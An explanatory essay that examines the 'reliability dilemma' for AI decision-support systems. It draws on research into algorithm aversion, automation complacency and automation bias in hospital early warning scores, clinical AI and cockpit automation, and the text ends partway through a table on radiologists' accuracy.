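# The reliability dilemma for AI decision-support systems

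## What the dilemma claims

An AI decision-support system is software that gives a person an assessment or recommendation but formally leaves the decision to that person. Hospitals use these systems to identify patients at risk, and armed forces are starting to use them in command and planning. Leaving the decision to a person makes sense largely because the person can catch the software's mistakes. The reliability dilemma is an argument that this safeguard fails, because people who think a system is less reliable than human judgement will not use it, and people who think it is more reliable will no longer check it.

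Both outcomes occur on ordinary hospital wards. Many hospitals have software that combines a patient's pulse, breathing, blood pressure and other measurements into an early warning score and alerts a nurse when the score crosses a threshold. *Deciding with the machine* (Limongi, 2026), a nursing editorial, sketches two scenes. In one, a nurse receives her third sepsis alert of the night for patients who seem stable when she examines them, and after weeks of false alarms she dismisses it by reflex. In the other, a novice delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because the system has flagged nothing.

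Limongi offers these scenes as illustrations, but clinicians describe much the same from experience. For *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* (2024), Blythe, Naicker and colleagues interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors at two Brisbane hospitals that use a simple vital-signs score without machine learning. The larger hospital had about 150,000 alerts and about 116,000 admissions in 2019. One junior doctor complained of night calls about patients whose blood pressure always ran low and had slipped just below the level that triggers an alert. Several nurses had seen colleagues suspect that a patient was getting worse but fail to act because the score was still below the threshold. Hospital rules required staff to respond to every alert, so those who doubted the alerts grew irritated but still responded. In *Wearable Electronic Monitoring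 of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 scoping review, 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerting reported mainly negative effects, including staff on other wards ignoring alarms or switching them off.

### The argument in three premises

1. People use a decision-support system only if it seems to them more reliable than unaided human judgement.
2. Once it seems so, they scrutinise its output less.
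3. The system still makes errors that only scrutiny would catch.

Therefore people either leave the system unused or use it without an effective human check.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers human oversight effective when it tangibly improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. By that standard, a nurse who confirms every score without looking at the patient provides no effective check, even if she records each confirmation.

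Premise 1 implies a *deployment threshold*, a level of perceived reliability below which an organisation or a user will not use the system. Many writers assume something similar. *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Schwartz, George and colleagues, 2022) calls clinicians' trust essential for adoption and lists perceived accuracy among its sources. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, starts from the same view of military decision-making. Neither statement tests the premise. Steady, voluntary use of a system that its users rate below their own judgement would refute it. The Brisbane interviews come close to an example. Doctors there gave more weight to a nurse's worry than to the score, yet clinicians still valued the score for deciding whom to see first and for supporting a call to a senior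 colleague. But the hospitals required them to use the score, so nobody knows whether they would have chosen it.

It also matters whose opinion counts, because managers buy the software that nurses have to use. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) point out in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* that health systems pick these tools without comparative data. When they compared six scores, the most widely available one, the Epic Deterioration Index, had the lowest share of true alerts. An organisation can thus install a system and leave it switched on while its staff ignore it, and such a system also counts as "unused".

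In premise 2, *scrutiny* is the effort a person spends checking an output against other evidence before acting on it. The premise would be false if people who came to regard a system as better than themselves still opened the chart and examined the patient as often as before. Researchers can observe this directly, and laboratory studies of monitoring do roughly that. The harder problem is that the conclusion follows only if checking falls far enough for the errors in premise 3 to get through. A nurse who used to look at the chart ten times a shift and now looks six times may still notice what the software missed.

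The argument depends on two levels of perceived reliability: the deployment threshold and the level above which people check too little to catch the errors that matter. If the second level is at or below the first, every system in use lacks an effective check and the dilemma is strict. If the second level is higher, there is a range between them in which people both use the system and check it properly. Whether this range exists for a given task, and how wide it is, are empirical questions, and the answers may differ between a ward nurse and a radar operator.

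Premise 3 can fail in two ways. First, losing human scrutiny may do little harm because the remaining errors are very rare or harmless, or because a laboratory test or a separate alarm catches them. Second, the person may check as carefully as anyone could and still miss the error because they lack information, skill or time. Scrutiny would then catch nothing, so the premise would be false, but the human would still not be an effective safeguard. Lack of time is the usual reason for missing errors in a *high-tempo decision*, one whose deadline or place in a fast queue leaves seconds or minutes for checking.

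### Terms that are easy to confuse

*Reliability* is the share of cases of a stated kind, under stated conditions, in which the system's output is correct. *Perceived reliability* is how reliable users or their organisation believe the system to be. The first two premises concern perceived reliability and the third concerns actual reliability, and the two can differ widely. A poor system with a good reputation will be used often and checked little, which is the worst combination, while a good system with a poor reputation will go unused. Psychologists use the term *algorithm aversion* for cases where people reject a system's advice even though they know, or have been shown, that it is better than the alternative.

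*Trust* is the attitude that the system will perform well in a situation where the user could be harmed if it does not. This definition follows Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that did much to establish the vocabulary. Balis and O'Neill find no standard definition of trust in AI, but observe that most definitions involve vulnerability. *Reliance* is the observable behaviour of following the system's output. Lee and See separate the two because trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it. A person may also distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway, as Raees and Papangelis note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). The Brisbane nurses who waited for the threshold may be an example of this. Their senior colleagues blamed training that taught staff to react to scores with fixed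 responses, and a nurse can follow such a routine without any view of how accurate the score is.

A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence for premise 2. Counting how often people agree with the system is not much better, because someone who accepts every recommendation from an accurate system will score well without showing that they can spot a bad one. Raees and Papangelis adopt a definition based on whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Their search of work since 2018 produced 729 results, but only 22 were experiments that measured this objectively. Of those 22, 20 used novices, so there is little direct evidence about professionals.

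*Automation complacency* means monitoring a system less closely than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Checking a very dependable system less often than a shaky one is therefore not in itself complacent. Complacency concerns attention and can last a whole shift without consequence if the software makes no mistakes. *Automation bias* means following wrong advice, an error of commission, or missing a problem because the system raised no alert, an error of omission. It shows only in a decision, when the system is wrong and the person errs as a result. A doctor who studies a case carefully but abandons the right answer because of a mistaken recommendation shows bias without complacency.

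An *override* is a person's decision to depart from the system's recommendation. An override alone doesn't show how well the person checked the recommendation. For example, Limongi's tired nurse overrides the alert when she clicks it away, and she is wrong to do so if the patient has sepsis.

### Why average accuracy does not settle the single case

*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches the system's reliability in the case at hand. Most of the difficulty is in judging the individual case, because users usually know only a system's average reliability, if that.

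Figures from a hospital comparison by Edelson and colleagues show this. They tested whether each of the six scores predicted death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, using 362,926 admissions to seven hospital campuses in the Yale New Haven system. A machine-learning system called eCART performed best. Edelson lists a company, AgileMD, among her affiliations, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking, though not about the errors that follow. At its high-risk threshold, eCART flagged 42.5% of the observations that preceded a deterioration and gave no alert for 98.4% of the others, and 23.3% of its alerts were correct. Those rates imply roughly the following for every 10,000 observations.

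| | Patient deteriorates within 24 hours | Patient does not |
|---|---|---|
| eCART alerts | 47 | 153 |
| eCART does not alert | 63 | 9,737 |

eCART's output is correct in 9,784 of 10,000 observations, or about 98%. A nurse who applied that figure to an individual alert would be badly mistaken, because fewer than one in four alerts precede a deterioration. When eCART does not alert, it is correct more than 99% of the time, but it still misses more than half of the observations that precede a deterioration. Deterioration is so rare at any one moment that a broken system that never alerted would be correct 98.9% of the time, more often than eCART.

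A single figure cannot fully describe eCART's accuracy, because the results depend on what counts as a case and on the conditions of use. Over a whole hospital stay, eCART crossed the same threshold at least once for 76% of the patients who deteriorated, much higher than 42.5%. Some apparent false alarms may have been patients whom staff treated in time, because rapid-response nurses at four of the campuses were receiving alerts on their phones. Performance also varied by campus, from 0.866 to 0.931 on a standard measure of how well a score ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

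A user who knew every one of these rates still would not know which of the 200 alerts were the 47 true ones. The user's trust would lack what Lee and See call *resolution*, which is low when large differences in what a system can do produce only small differences in how far people trust it. A nurse who trusts the score to the right average degree, but equally for every patient, is well calibrated overall, but her trust does not help the patient whose score is wrong. To do better, she needs evidence that the score leaves out, such as the patient's usual blood pressure or how he looks. Gathering that evidence is the scrutiny that, according to premise 2, she can be expected to give up.

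### Bainbridge, and Parasuraman and Riley

The parts of the argument are more than forty years old. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about process plants and flight decks, where machines controlled the process and people watched for faults. She called it a serious irony that engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to monitor whether it is working. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) repeats this point. It then applies her notion of an irony, a solution that enlarges a problem instead of removing it, to human factors itself, the field that studies how people work with technology.

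Bainbridge gave two reasons why the monitoring fails. The first is that operators will not watch a machine closely once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The second is that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough, the monitor has no sound basis for accepting some and refusing others. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. This second reason goes further than the dilemma, because it applies even to operators who are paying full attention.

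Bainbridge also recognized the problem with less reliable systems. She advised against deliberately making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting it. She cited a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer aid than without one, because the operator made the decisions anyway and had the added work of checking the computer. She also described an automated plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present. She attributed this to the operators' wish to keep their skills and standing. If she was right, people can refuse a system for reasons unrelated to its perceived reliability. Premise 1 does not cover these reasons, because it makes perceived superiority necessary for use without making it sufficient.

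The standard names for the two failures come from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 divided how people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, which they found was commonly caused by false alarms. These multiply when designers set an alarm without considering how rare the condition is. The 153 false alerts in the table above are an example. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without considering the effect on the operators, whose role becomes a by-product of the automation.

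Parasuraman and Riley thought that better design, training and policy could improve matters. The reliability dilemma, like the related argument that philosophers call "the control problem", is much more pessimistic, because it implies that what reduces disuse also causes misuse. Fewer false alarms make staff more willing to use a system and, by premise 2, less inclined to check it. Whether reducing disuse leads to misuse depends on how quickly checking declines as confidence grows, and on how much confidence people need before they will use a system at all.

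## Why a system must seem better than people before it is used

Premise 1 is that people use a decision-support system only if it seems to them more reliable than unaided human judgement. This could be a psychological claim that users reject an aid they think is no better than they are. It could also be an institutional claim that nobody can justify buying or certifying an aid that is worse than the staff, or a normative claim that nobody ought to use such an aid even if users and managers would accept it.

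These claims need different evidence and can lead to different deployment thresholds. For instance, nurses may want a tool that their hospital's lawyers would not approve.

### What people choose after seeing a system err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known evidence for the psychological claim, from five studies with 2,367 participants in all. In the basic design, participants played an admissions officer and predicted how well real MBA students had done, using application data such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some participants first saw how 15 of the model's forecasts turned out, some made 15 forecasts themselves and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus for ten more students would depend on the model's forecasts or their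 own. The bonus was a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual performance.

The model was more accurate in every study. People's forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in the MBA task, and 90–97% more in a second task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts, 610 had seen the model do better. These 610 were also less likely to bet on it, although in one of the four studies that could measure this, the difference could have been due to chance. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.63 among those who had seen both sets. Confidence in their own forecasts barely differed between the two groups, at 2.70 and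 2.66, although people made larger errors than the model.

Most participants chose the model only if they had more confidence in it than in the human forecaster, which bears directly on premise 1. When they had equal confidence in both, most chose the human.

Part of the explanation may be that people expect too much of machines. In the larger of the two airline studies, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. Dzindolet and colleagues had described this expectation in 2002, based on three experiments with nearly 275 students on a visual detection task. The students tended to rely on themselves rather than on any aid. They said they favoured automated aids over human ones, but they were more likely to neglect the automated aid. The researchers attributed this discrepancy to a "perfect automation" schema,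 a belief that machines perform almost flawlessly, which makes each error stand out.

*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) offered a more general explanation, based on nine studies with 4,820 participants. It found that each additional unit of error matters less to people than the one before. Missing by 5 points feels much worse than a perfect forecast, while missing by 30 feels only slightly worse than missing by 25. Someone who sees errors this way will prefer the method with the best chance of a nearly perfect answer, even if it does worse on average. Suppose an algorithm always misses by 10 points, while a person is exactly right one time in four and otherwise misses by 20. Someone with this preference would choose the person, despite the person's higher average error of 15, because the algorithm is never exactly right.

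No algorithm can give near-perfect answers in unpredictable domains, and study participants were less willing to use even the best possible algorithm in those domains. In a passage quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future*, Dietvorst and Bharti warn that waiting for better technology will not solve this. Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst works, describes a study in which participants who learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal kept to human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. Dietvorst attributes this to people treating human judgement as the default and asking whether the algorithm meets a target, when they should ask whether it beats the human. If he is right, people may not use a system that seems better than they are unless it also meets a target well above human performance.

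This explanation does not fit all of the earlier results. In the larger airline study, participants in every condition thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Among the individuals who thought so, 63% of those who had not seen its results bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. Watching a machine fail seems to make some people less willing to use it, even when they still rate it above themselves.

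These bets also may not represent decision support well. The participants were students and online workers with at most ten dollars at stake, and they had to commit in advance either to the model's forecasts or to their own. A doctor who sees a risk score can instead let it shift her opinion a little. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) measured this kind of partial use. In six experiments, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person, although they gave too little weight to advice in general. Logg and colleagues also point out that other researchers have cited the 2015 paper as evidence of how often people use algorithms, when it is about the effect of seeing an algorithm err. According to *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, that effect disappears as the AI's reported error gets smaller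 or the human forecaster's gets larger.

Partial use is a serious problem for the psychological claim that a system must seem better than people before they will use it. Someone who moves her estimate a third of the way towards a system's figure is using the system while still giving her own judgement more weight. This is also sensible if the system is somewhat worse than she is but makes different mistakes.

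The threshold also varies with the user. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logic questions with advice from an AI system. Those who overestimated their own performance relied on the advice less than others did, so a system can be good enough for one user but not for a colleague with the same skills. A tutorial that showed participants their mistakes made their self-assessments more accurate. But people who had previously underrated themselves then used the advice less well, possibly because they now thought they were better than the system. Professionals may be harder to convince than the public. *Knowing About Knowing* cites evidence from Logg's team that experts can discount algorithmic advice more than lay people do. Soldiers in experiments have also rejected correct advice.

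Dietvorst and colleagues later found, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Users of decision-support systems have this control by definition, so the threshold for using these systems should be lower than in the all-or-nothing bets.

### Do institutions ask too much of machines?

If organisations share these attitudes, they will turn down systems that would have helped. In the law review article *Robophobia*, Woods argues that they do. He thinks an algorithm should be judged by whether it outperforms the current method, but says people routinely demand that it be almost perfect. After one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed a pedestrian, Arizona's governor shut down the company's programme. Crashes involving human drivers killed 1,010 people in the state in 2018, and the governor announced no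 policy change in response. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm that reportedly favoured men for engineering jobs, although Woods found no evidence in the press coverage that it was worse than human screening. He also cites a survey in which judges assigned more responsibility to an autonomous vehicle than to a human-driven one for the same conduct, and awarded higher damages.

Woods makes a fair case that institutions sometimes require systems to perform better than people, though some of his evidence is weak. He compares Tesla's report of one crash per 3.34 million miles with its semi-autonomous technology engaged with a national rate of one per 492,000 miles. But the Tesla figure is for cars supervised by a person, so it cannot show that the machine alone is better than the person. The national figure also covers cars of every age on every kind of road. Distrust of AI also varies by task.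 In the survey *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains*, 56.7% of respondents trusted a doctor more than AI on medical treatment, but only 42.1% trusted human drivers more than self-driving systems.

Many of his examples also concern machines that act without a person deciding each case, such as self-driving cars and weapons that select their own targets. An organisation may reasonably hold such a machine to a higher standard than software that advises a doctor.

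The best objection to Woods starts from his concessions that one bad algorithm can do damage across millions of decisions and that people sometimes overrely on machines they initially distrusted. A thousand human screeners who each wrongly reject 5% of applicants make as many errors as one algorithm with the same error rate and total workload, but they have different blind spots, so an applicant rejected by one may succeed with another. If every employer uses the same algorithm, the same applicants may fail everywhere. Overreliance strengthens the case for a strict test before adoption. If staff will stop examining a system's output once they are used to it, the decision to adopt it may be the last time anyone examines it closely. A strict standard may therefore be a sensible precaution, even if it looks unfair given the system's average accuracy.

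### The argument for a better-than-human standard

Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, develop this thought into a normative argument. Its steps are roughly as follows.

1. High-stakes decisions should remain under effective human control, which includes being able to correct or stop a system in time to avert the worst effects.
2. People whose only task is to monitor a mostly reliable system become complacent, experts as much as novices, and training does little to prevent it.
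3. Many of the errors such a system makes will therefore get past the person monitoring it.
4. As a system approaches perfect reliability, the danger from complacency falls almost to zero, because so few errors remain.

They conclude that, with some exceptions, nobody should use an algorithmic tool for high-stakes or safety-critical decisions unless it is significantly "better than human" at the task.

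But this remedy weakens supervision. A hospital that accepts only systems that make fewer errors than its specialists will end up with systems its staff see no reason to check. Zerilli and colleagues accept this, but reply that complacency may persist but no longer matters much, because a person who simply follows a sufficiently accurate system will rarely go wrong. The system's accuracy then keeps patients safe, while the doctor who signs the decision contributes little. They thus concede that there is no effective human check and deny that one is still needed. It is hard to see how this leaves a person in effective control, which was their starting point.

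Their reply also requires the system to be nearly perfect, a much higher standard than being better than people, though they often treat the two as the same. One of their examples is software that predicted US Supreme Court rulings with 75% accuracy, against 60% for a group of 83 legal experts. They list case prediction among the technologies that do not pose the control problem as such. A lawyer who followed this software without thinking would do better than the experts on average, but she would still be wrong in one case out of four, and nobody would catch those errors. In a field where even experts are often wrong, a system can outperform them and still make many errors that a check could find.

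A simple calculation shows how much of the argument depends on supervision failing. Let *h* be the expert's error rate when working alone, *s* the system's error rate, and *c* the share of the system's errors that a supervisor notices and corrects. Using the system leaves an error rate of *s*(1 − *c*), so it improves on the expert when

*s* < *h* / (1 − *c*).

If the supervisor catches nothing, *c* is zero and the condition becomes *s* < *h*, so the system must be better than the expert. If she catches half the errors, the system can make almost twice as many errors as the expert and still help. The true limit is lower because checking takes time and supervisors also overrule correct outputs. But the normative threshold still depends on how well people check, so premise 1 in its normative form relies partly on premise 2. Someone who doubts that checking declines has less reason to insist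 on better-than-human systems.

The less accurate of two systems can even leave fewer errors once a person checks its output. Suppose an expert working alone is wrong in 10% of cases. One system is wrong in 15%, but its poor reputation keeps the supervisor alert and she catches half its errors, leaving 7.5%. Another is wrong in only 8%, but nobody checks it, so all 8% remain. These figures are invented, and whether a real supervisor would stay that alert is an empirical question. But an organisation that compares only the systems' accuracy could choose the arrangement that leaves more errors.

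Zerilli and colleagues make their main exception for plainly imperfect tools that have information people lack or process it in ways people cannot, such as those that statistically estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. Users of a poor tool don't trust it enough to become complacent, so they remain involved in the decision. A tool might also offset human weaknesses such as fatigue. Zerilli and colleagues still urge caution, because complacency may return unnoticed as such a tool improves. Where possible, they prefer to divide a decision so that people and highly reliable software handle separate parts.

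Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, describes earlier reviews which found that automation interfered with performance when it was less than about 70% reliable. He cautions that this figure averages widely varying studies. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, aids that were 85% or 96% reliable improved people's ability to tell signals from noise, though participants benefited much less than they could have. A 60% reliable aid did not improve this ability. Both results compare how well people do with and without an aid. An aid can improve a person's performance without being more accurate than the person, as long as the person gives it suitable weight.

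### Systems that people use for other reasons

Ordinary purchases are a problem for the institutional claim. Organisations buy software to save time or money, or to handle more cases than their staff can, often without knowing how it compares with those staff. Edelson and colleagues found that hospitals choose early warning scores without comparative data. Zerilli and colleagues cite an AI Now Institute report on a tool in Washington, D.C., that was used for 14 years before anyone successfully challenged it in court. The institute blamed a long-held assumption that the tool had been rigorously validated. This case is compatible with the institutional claim if the claim is about perceived reliability, but then an untested assumption can be enough to meet the threshold.

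New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation is a clearer example of an organization turning to an algorithm to handle volume. It handles about two million injury claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. In 2018 it was planning to introduce an algorithm that would approve simple claims automatically and pass the rest to staff, to shorten waits and send complex claims to the right teams. This goes beyond decision support, since no person decides the simple claims. But the corporation could pursue both aims without believing that the software judged claims better than its staff, and a mistake would do a claimant little harm because the algorithm could not reject anyone.

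Employees often can't choose whether to use a system. Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced software to help caseworkers decide which calls to a child welfare hotline to follow up. Virginia Eubanks reports in *Automating Inequality* that caseworkers were tempted to adjust their own risk estimates to match the model's. The county had decided to adopt the system, so the caseworkers' opinion of it could affect only how they used it. The Brisbane nurses were in the same position, since their hospitals required them to respond to every alert.

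Speed and scale complicate the comparison. In high-frequency trading, software completes trades faster than any monitor can follow, so there is no unaided human performance to compare it with. A nurse could judge any one patient better than an early warning score does, but she cannot watch thirty patients at once, so the score is worth having if it does better than leaving them unwatched. Premise 1 can cover these cases if "unaided human judgement" means whatever people could manage with the time and staff available, but this makes the premise much weaker. A nurse who thinks the score is better than leaving patients unwatched need not think it better than her own judgement at the bedside, so she has no reason to stop examining patients when she gets there.

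Surveys appear to offer a more direct counterexample. In *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"*, Kreps, George and colleagues (2023) asked 1,008 Americans in October 2022 about hypothetical uses of AI in armed drones, surgery, police surveillance, cars and social media moderation. The descriptions varied in how accurate the system was, how much it did without a human, and who regulated it. Respondents rated their support for each use and their trust in it. Support exceeded trust in all five areas, by 0.045 to 0.059 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kreps and colleagues conclude that people will support AI they do not trust.

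The gap between support and trust is real but small, about a fifth of a point on the original five-point scale, and this average does not show how many people supported a system they distrusted. The gap was almost the same whether the description gave a human full control with no help from the machine (0.052) or gave the machine full control (0.049), so it may reflect how people answer the two questions more than how they feel about AI. A second experiment linked people's attitudes to expected benefits, efficiency, optimism about future safeguards and a fear of missing out, but it did not test the gap directly.

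The survey is weaker still as a test of premise 1, because respondents were asked whether they approved of other people using a system, not whether they thought it was better than a human. It does support the part of the premise that says accuracy matters to acceptance. Raising the stated accuracy from 85% to 99% increased support by 0.39 points on the five-point scale, about twice the gap between support and trust. But there is no sign in the results that accuracy must exceed a human's for people to accept a system.

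Premise 1 is therefore false as a general statement about decision support. It holds only when the system's output will in effect be the decision, either because the user must choose outright between the system and herself or because nobody will have the time or inclination to check. In the first case, most of Dietvorst's participants wanted to have more confidence in the model than in the person. In the second, the normative argument holds, and a system that is worse than the person it replaces will do harm. Where people keep a real say, they can use a system they consider no better than themselves. The deployment threshold can then be lower than the level of confidence at which they check too little, so people can both use a system and check it.

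## How trust changes the way operators monitor

Premise 2 is that people scrutinise a system's output less once they think the system is more reliable than their own judgement. This could happen in several ways. Operators may turn their attention to other tasks, or accept the output instead of looking at the evidence, especially if checking is laborious. Rare failures are harder to spot than frequent ones, and skills fade when people stop using them. Someone who overrides a system may also face more blame for a mistake than someone who agrees with it.

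Only some of these mechanisms depend on trust. An operator who is overworked or afraid of blame may stop checking a system even if she has little trust in it, so better-calibrated trust would not solve her problem.

### Divided attention and rare failures

The first experimental evidence came from a flight simulation on a personal computer. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people who steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant throughout four 30-minute sessions for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant-reliability group caught substantially fewer of the routine's misses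 than the others did.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment in which 24 adults supervised an automated routine that monitored four gauges. The gauges malfunctioned 16 times every ten minutes. The routine caught 14 of these malfunctions (87.5%) at its more reliable setting and nine (56.25%) at its less reliable one. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had drifted and press a key. Participants whose routine varied in reliability were catching more than 80% of its misses after the first 40 minutes, while the detection rate of those whose routine had constant reliability stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the routine off to simulate a total failure. The constant-reliability group then improved but never caught up with the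 other group.

Among people with a constant routine, it made no significant difference to their monitoring whether the routine caught 87.5% of malfunctions or 56.25%. This fits the dilemma badly, because if people relax when a system seems better than they are, a routine that missed seven malfunctions out of 16 should have kept them more alert than one that missed two. Their monitoring did depend on whether the reliability changed. The researchers had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and keep that view if the device's behavior stays the same. The groups were small, however, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the level of reliability.

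A more recent experiment also suggests that early impressions last. Nourani and colleagues (2022) varied whether people first saw an intelligent system's strengths or its weaknesses. Those who saw its strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it.

The second of the 1993 experiments shows that monitoring depends heavily on workload. When watching the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. Participants in the 1992 experiment had two other tasks. The researchers told them to focus on those, but also warned them that the routine was imperfect and needed supervision. Their poor monitoring may therefore have been partly a result of following instructions. A ward nurse with eight patients is in a similar position, because an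 early warning score is partly meant to let her turn her attention elsewhere.

Cockpit automation is normally much more reliable than 87.5%. Bailey (2004) tested more realistic levels in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, where people watched a simulated aviation display for failures while flying by hand. One of the study's two experiments tested whether they could detect a single failure in three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, and people's monitoring of highly reliable systems kept getting worse as they gained experience. Trust rose with reliability, and monitoring worsened as trust rose. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) later published two experiments on the same questions in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*.

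These results are the closest laboratory support for premise 2, but the rarity of failures could partly explain them. A more reliable system fails less often, and someone who watches as closely as before may still miss a failure after hours without one. Bailey found that people who reported more trust and confidence monitored worse, which suggests that trust has an effect of its own. But poor monitoring could also increase trust, since a person who misses a system's failures will think it is more reliable than it is.

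A better test is to change what people believe about a system while its error rate stays the same. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants, includes a few such experiments. As premise 2 predicts, Kupfer and colleagues (2023) found that people using an AI dashboard to select job applicants checked its recommendations more thoroughly if they had learned that the AI could make errors. More thorough checking was also associated with more accurate decisions. However, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists positive or negative information about an AI tool and found no significant difference in how they diagnosed mammograms. Sato and colleagues (2020) found that people trusted a 70% reliable warning system more when the risk was high, but still monitored it effectively.

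Trust thus affects checking in some settings, but it is far from the only influence. In a dermatology experiment by Küper and colleagues (2025), trust accounted for at most 24.1% of the variation in how much people relied on the AI. Most of the 35 studies also provide little evidence about checking itself, because they usually measured how often people agreed with incorrect advice. Romeo and Conti also treat complacency and automation bias as the same thing. These studies therefore show that people often fail to catch the AI's errors, but not that they had stopped checking.

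### Accepting an answer to save effort

Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who studied airline pilots in the 1990s, thought of automation bias as a mental shortcut in which people use an automated cue instead of looking for and weighing information. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes one of the Mosier group's simulations, in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Cockpit indicators contradicted the advice, but 75% of the pilots shut down the engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

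A person might take such a shortcut without thinking the system is better than she is. Skitka and colleagues, who developed this account in 2000, found only a weak relationship between believing that computers make better decisions and following their wrong advice. They had found a strong relationship in earlier experiments, where all the relevant data were easy to see. They concluded that beliefs about the system matter less, and attention and effort matter more, when information is harder to obtain. If they are right, premise 2 describes simple checks better than laborious ones.

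Gaube and colleagues (2021) found a similar gap between opinion and behaviour among radiologists, who rated advice lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI but still relied on it. A hospital that surveyed these radiologists would conclude they were sceptical users.

The effort of checking helps explain an apparent conflict in the research. People in the 1993 experiment monitored well when they had nothing else to do, but a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in people doing a single task, such as interpreting an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The review's explanation, as Romeo and Conti summarise it, is that mental strain matters more than the number of tasks. The harder it is to verify that a system is correct, the more likely people are to trust it unduly. An operator can see at a glance that a pointer has drifted,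 but a doctor checking an automated ECG diagnosis has to interpret the recording herself, which is most of the work the software was meant to save. Bailey also found that the complexity of the monitoring task was one of the strongest influences on performance.

In a separate experiment, Lyell and colleagues gave 120 final-year medical students a simulated electronic prescribing system. In simple scenarios, incorrect decision support increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no decision support. The commission errors arose partly because students consulted less of the information that could have exposed the bad advice. This is close to what premise 2 describes, although the result does not show whether the students thought the system was better than they were or wanted to finish.

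The kind of error also matters. Matzen and colleagues (2024) found that people had more trouble noticing that an AI had missed a target than noticing a false alarm. A false alarm directs the operator to something she can examine, but to catch a miss she has to search the whole image. Trusting the system therefore saves her the most effort when it flags nothing, which is also when its output is hardest to check.

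Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) tried to bring these findings together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, that attention is central to both, and that both depend on the person, the situation and the system. According to Jovchevski and colleagues' summary of the review, bias tends to be greater when a system recommends a specific action than when it only supports analysis. For example, a nurse who sees only that a patient's breathing rate has risen for three hours has to work out what that means, but can follow an instruction to "call the doctor" without doing so.

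Not every experiment finds automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) studied employment decisions about teachers and found that people were more likely to follow an algorithm when its advice matched their stereotypes. They were more inclined to end the contracts of low-scoring teachers with Moroccan-sounding names than those of teachers with Dutch names and similar scores. Two other studies in Romeo and Conti's review also found confirmation bias and no automation bias. People with confirmation bias question a system mainly when they dislike its answer, so they are unlikely to catch errors that agree with their prejudices.

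### Lost skill and the risk of blame

Someone who checks an output also needs the skill to recognise when it is wrong. Two experiments in Romeo and Conti's review compared doctors with different levels of experience. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions from an AI, some of which were wrong. Bond and colleagues (2018) had 30 doctors, half of them cardiology fellows, interpret ECGs with automated diagnoses.

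| Doctors | Accuracy without wrong advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Radiologists, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Radiologists, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
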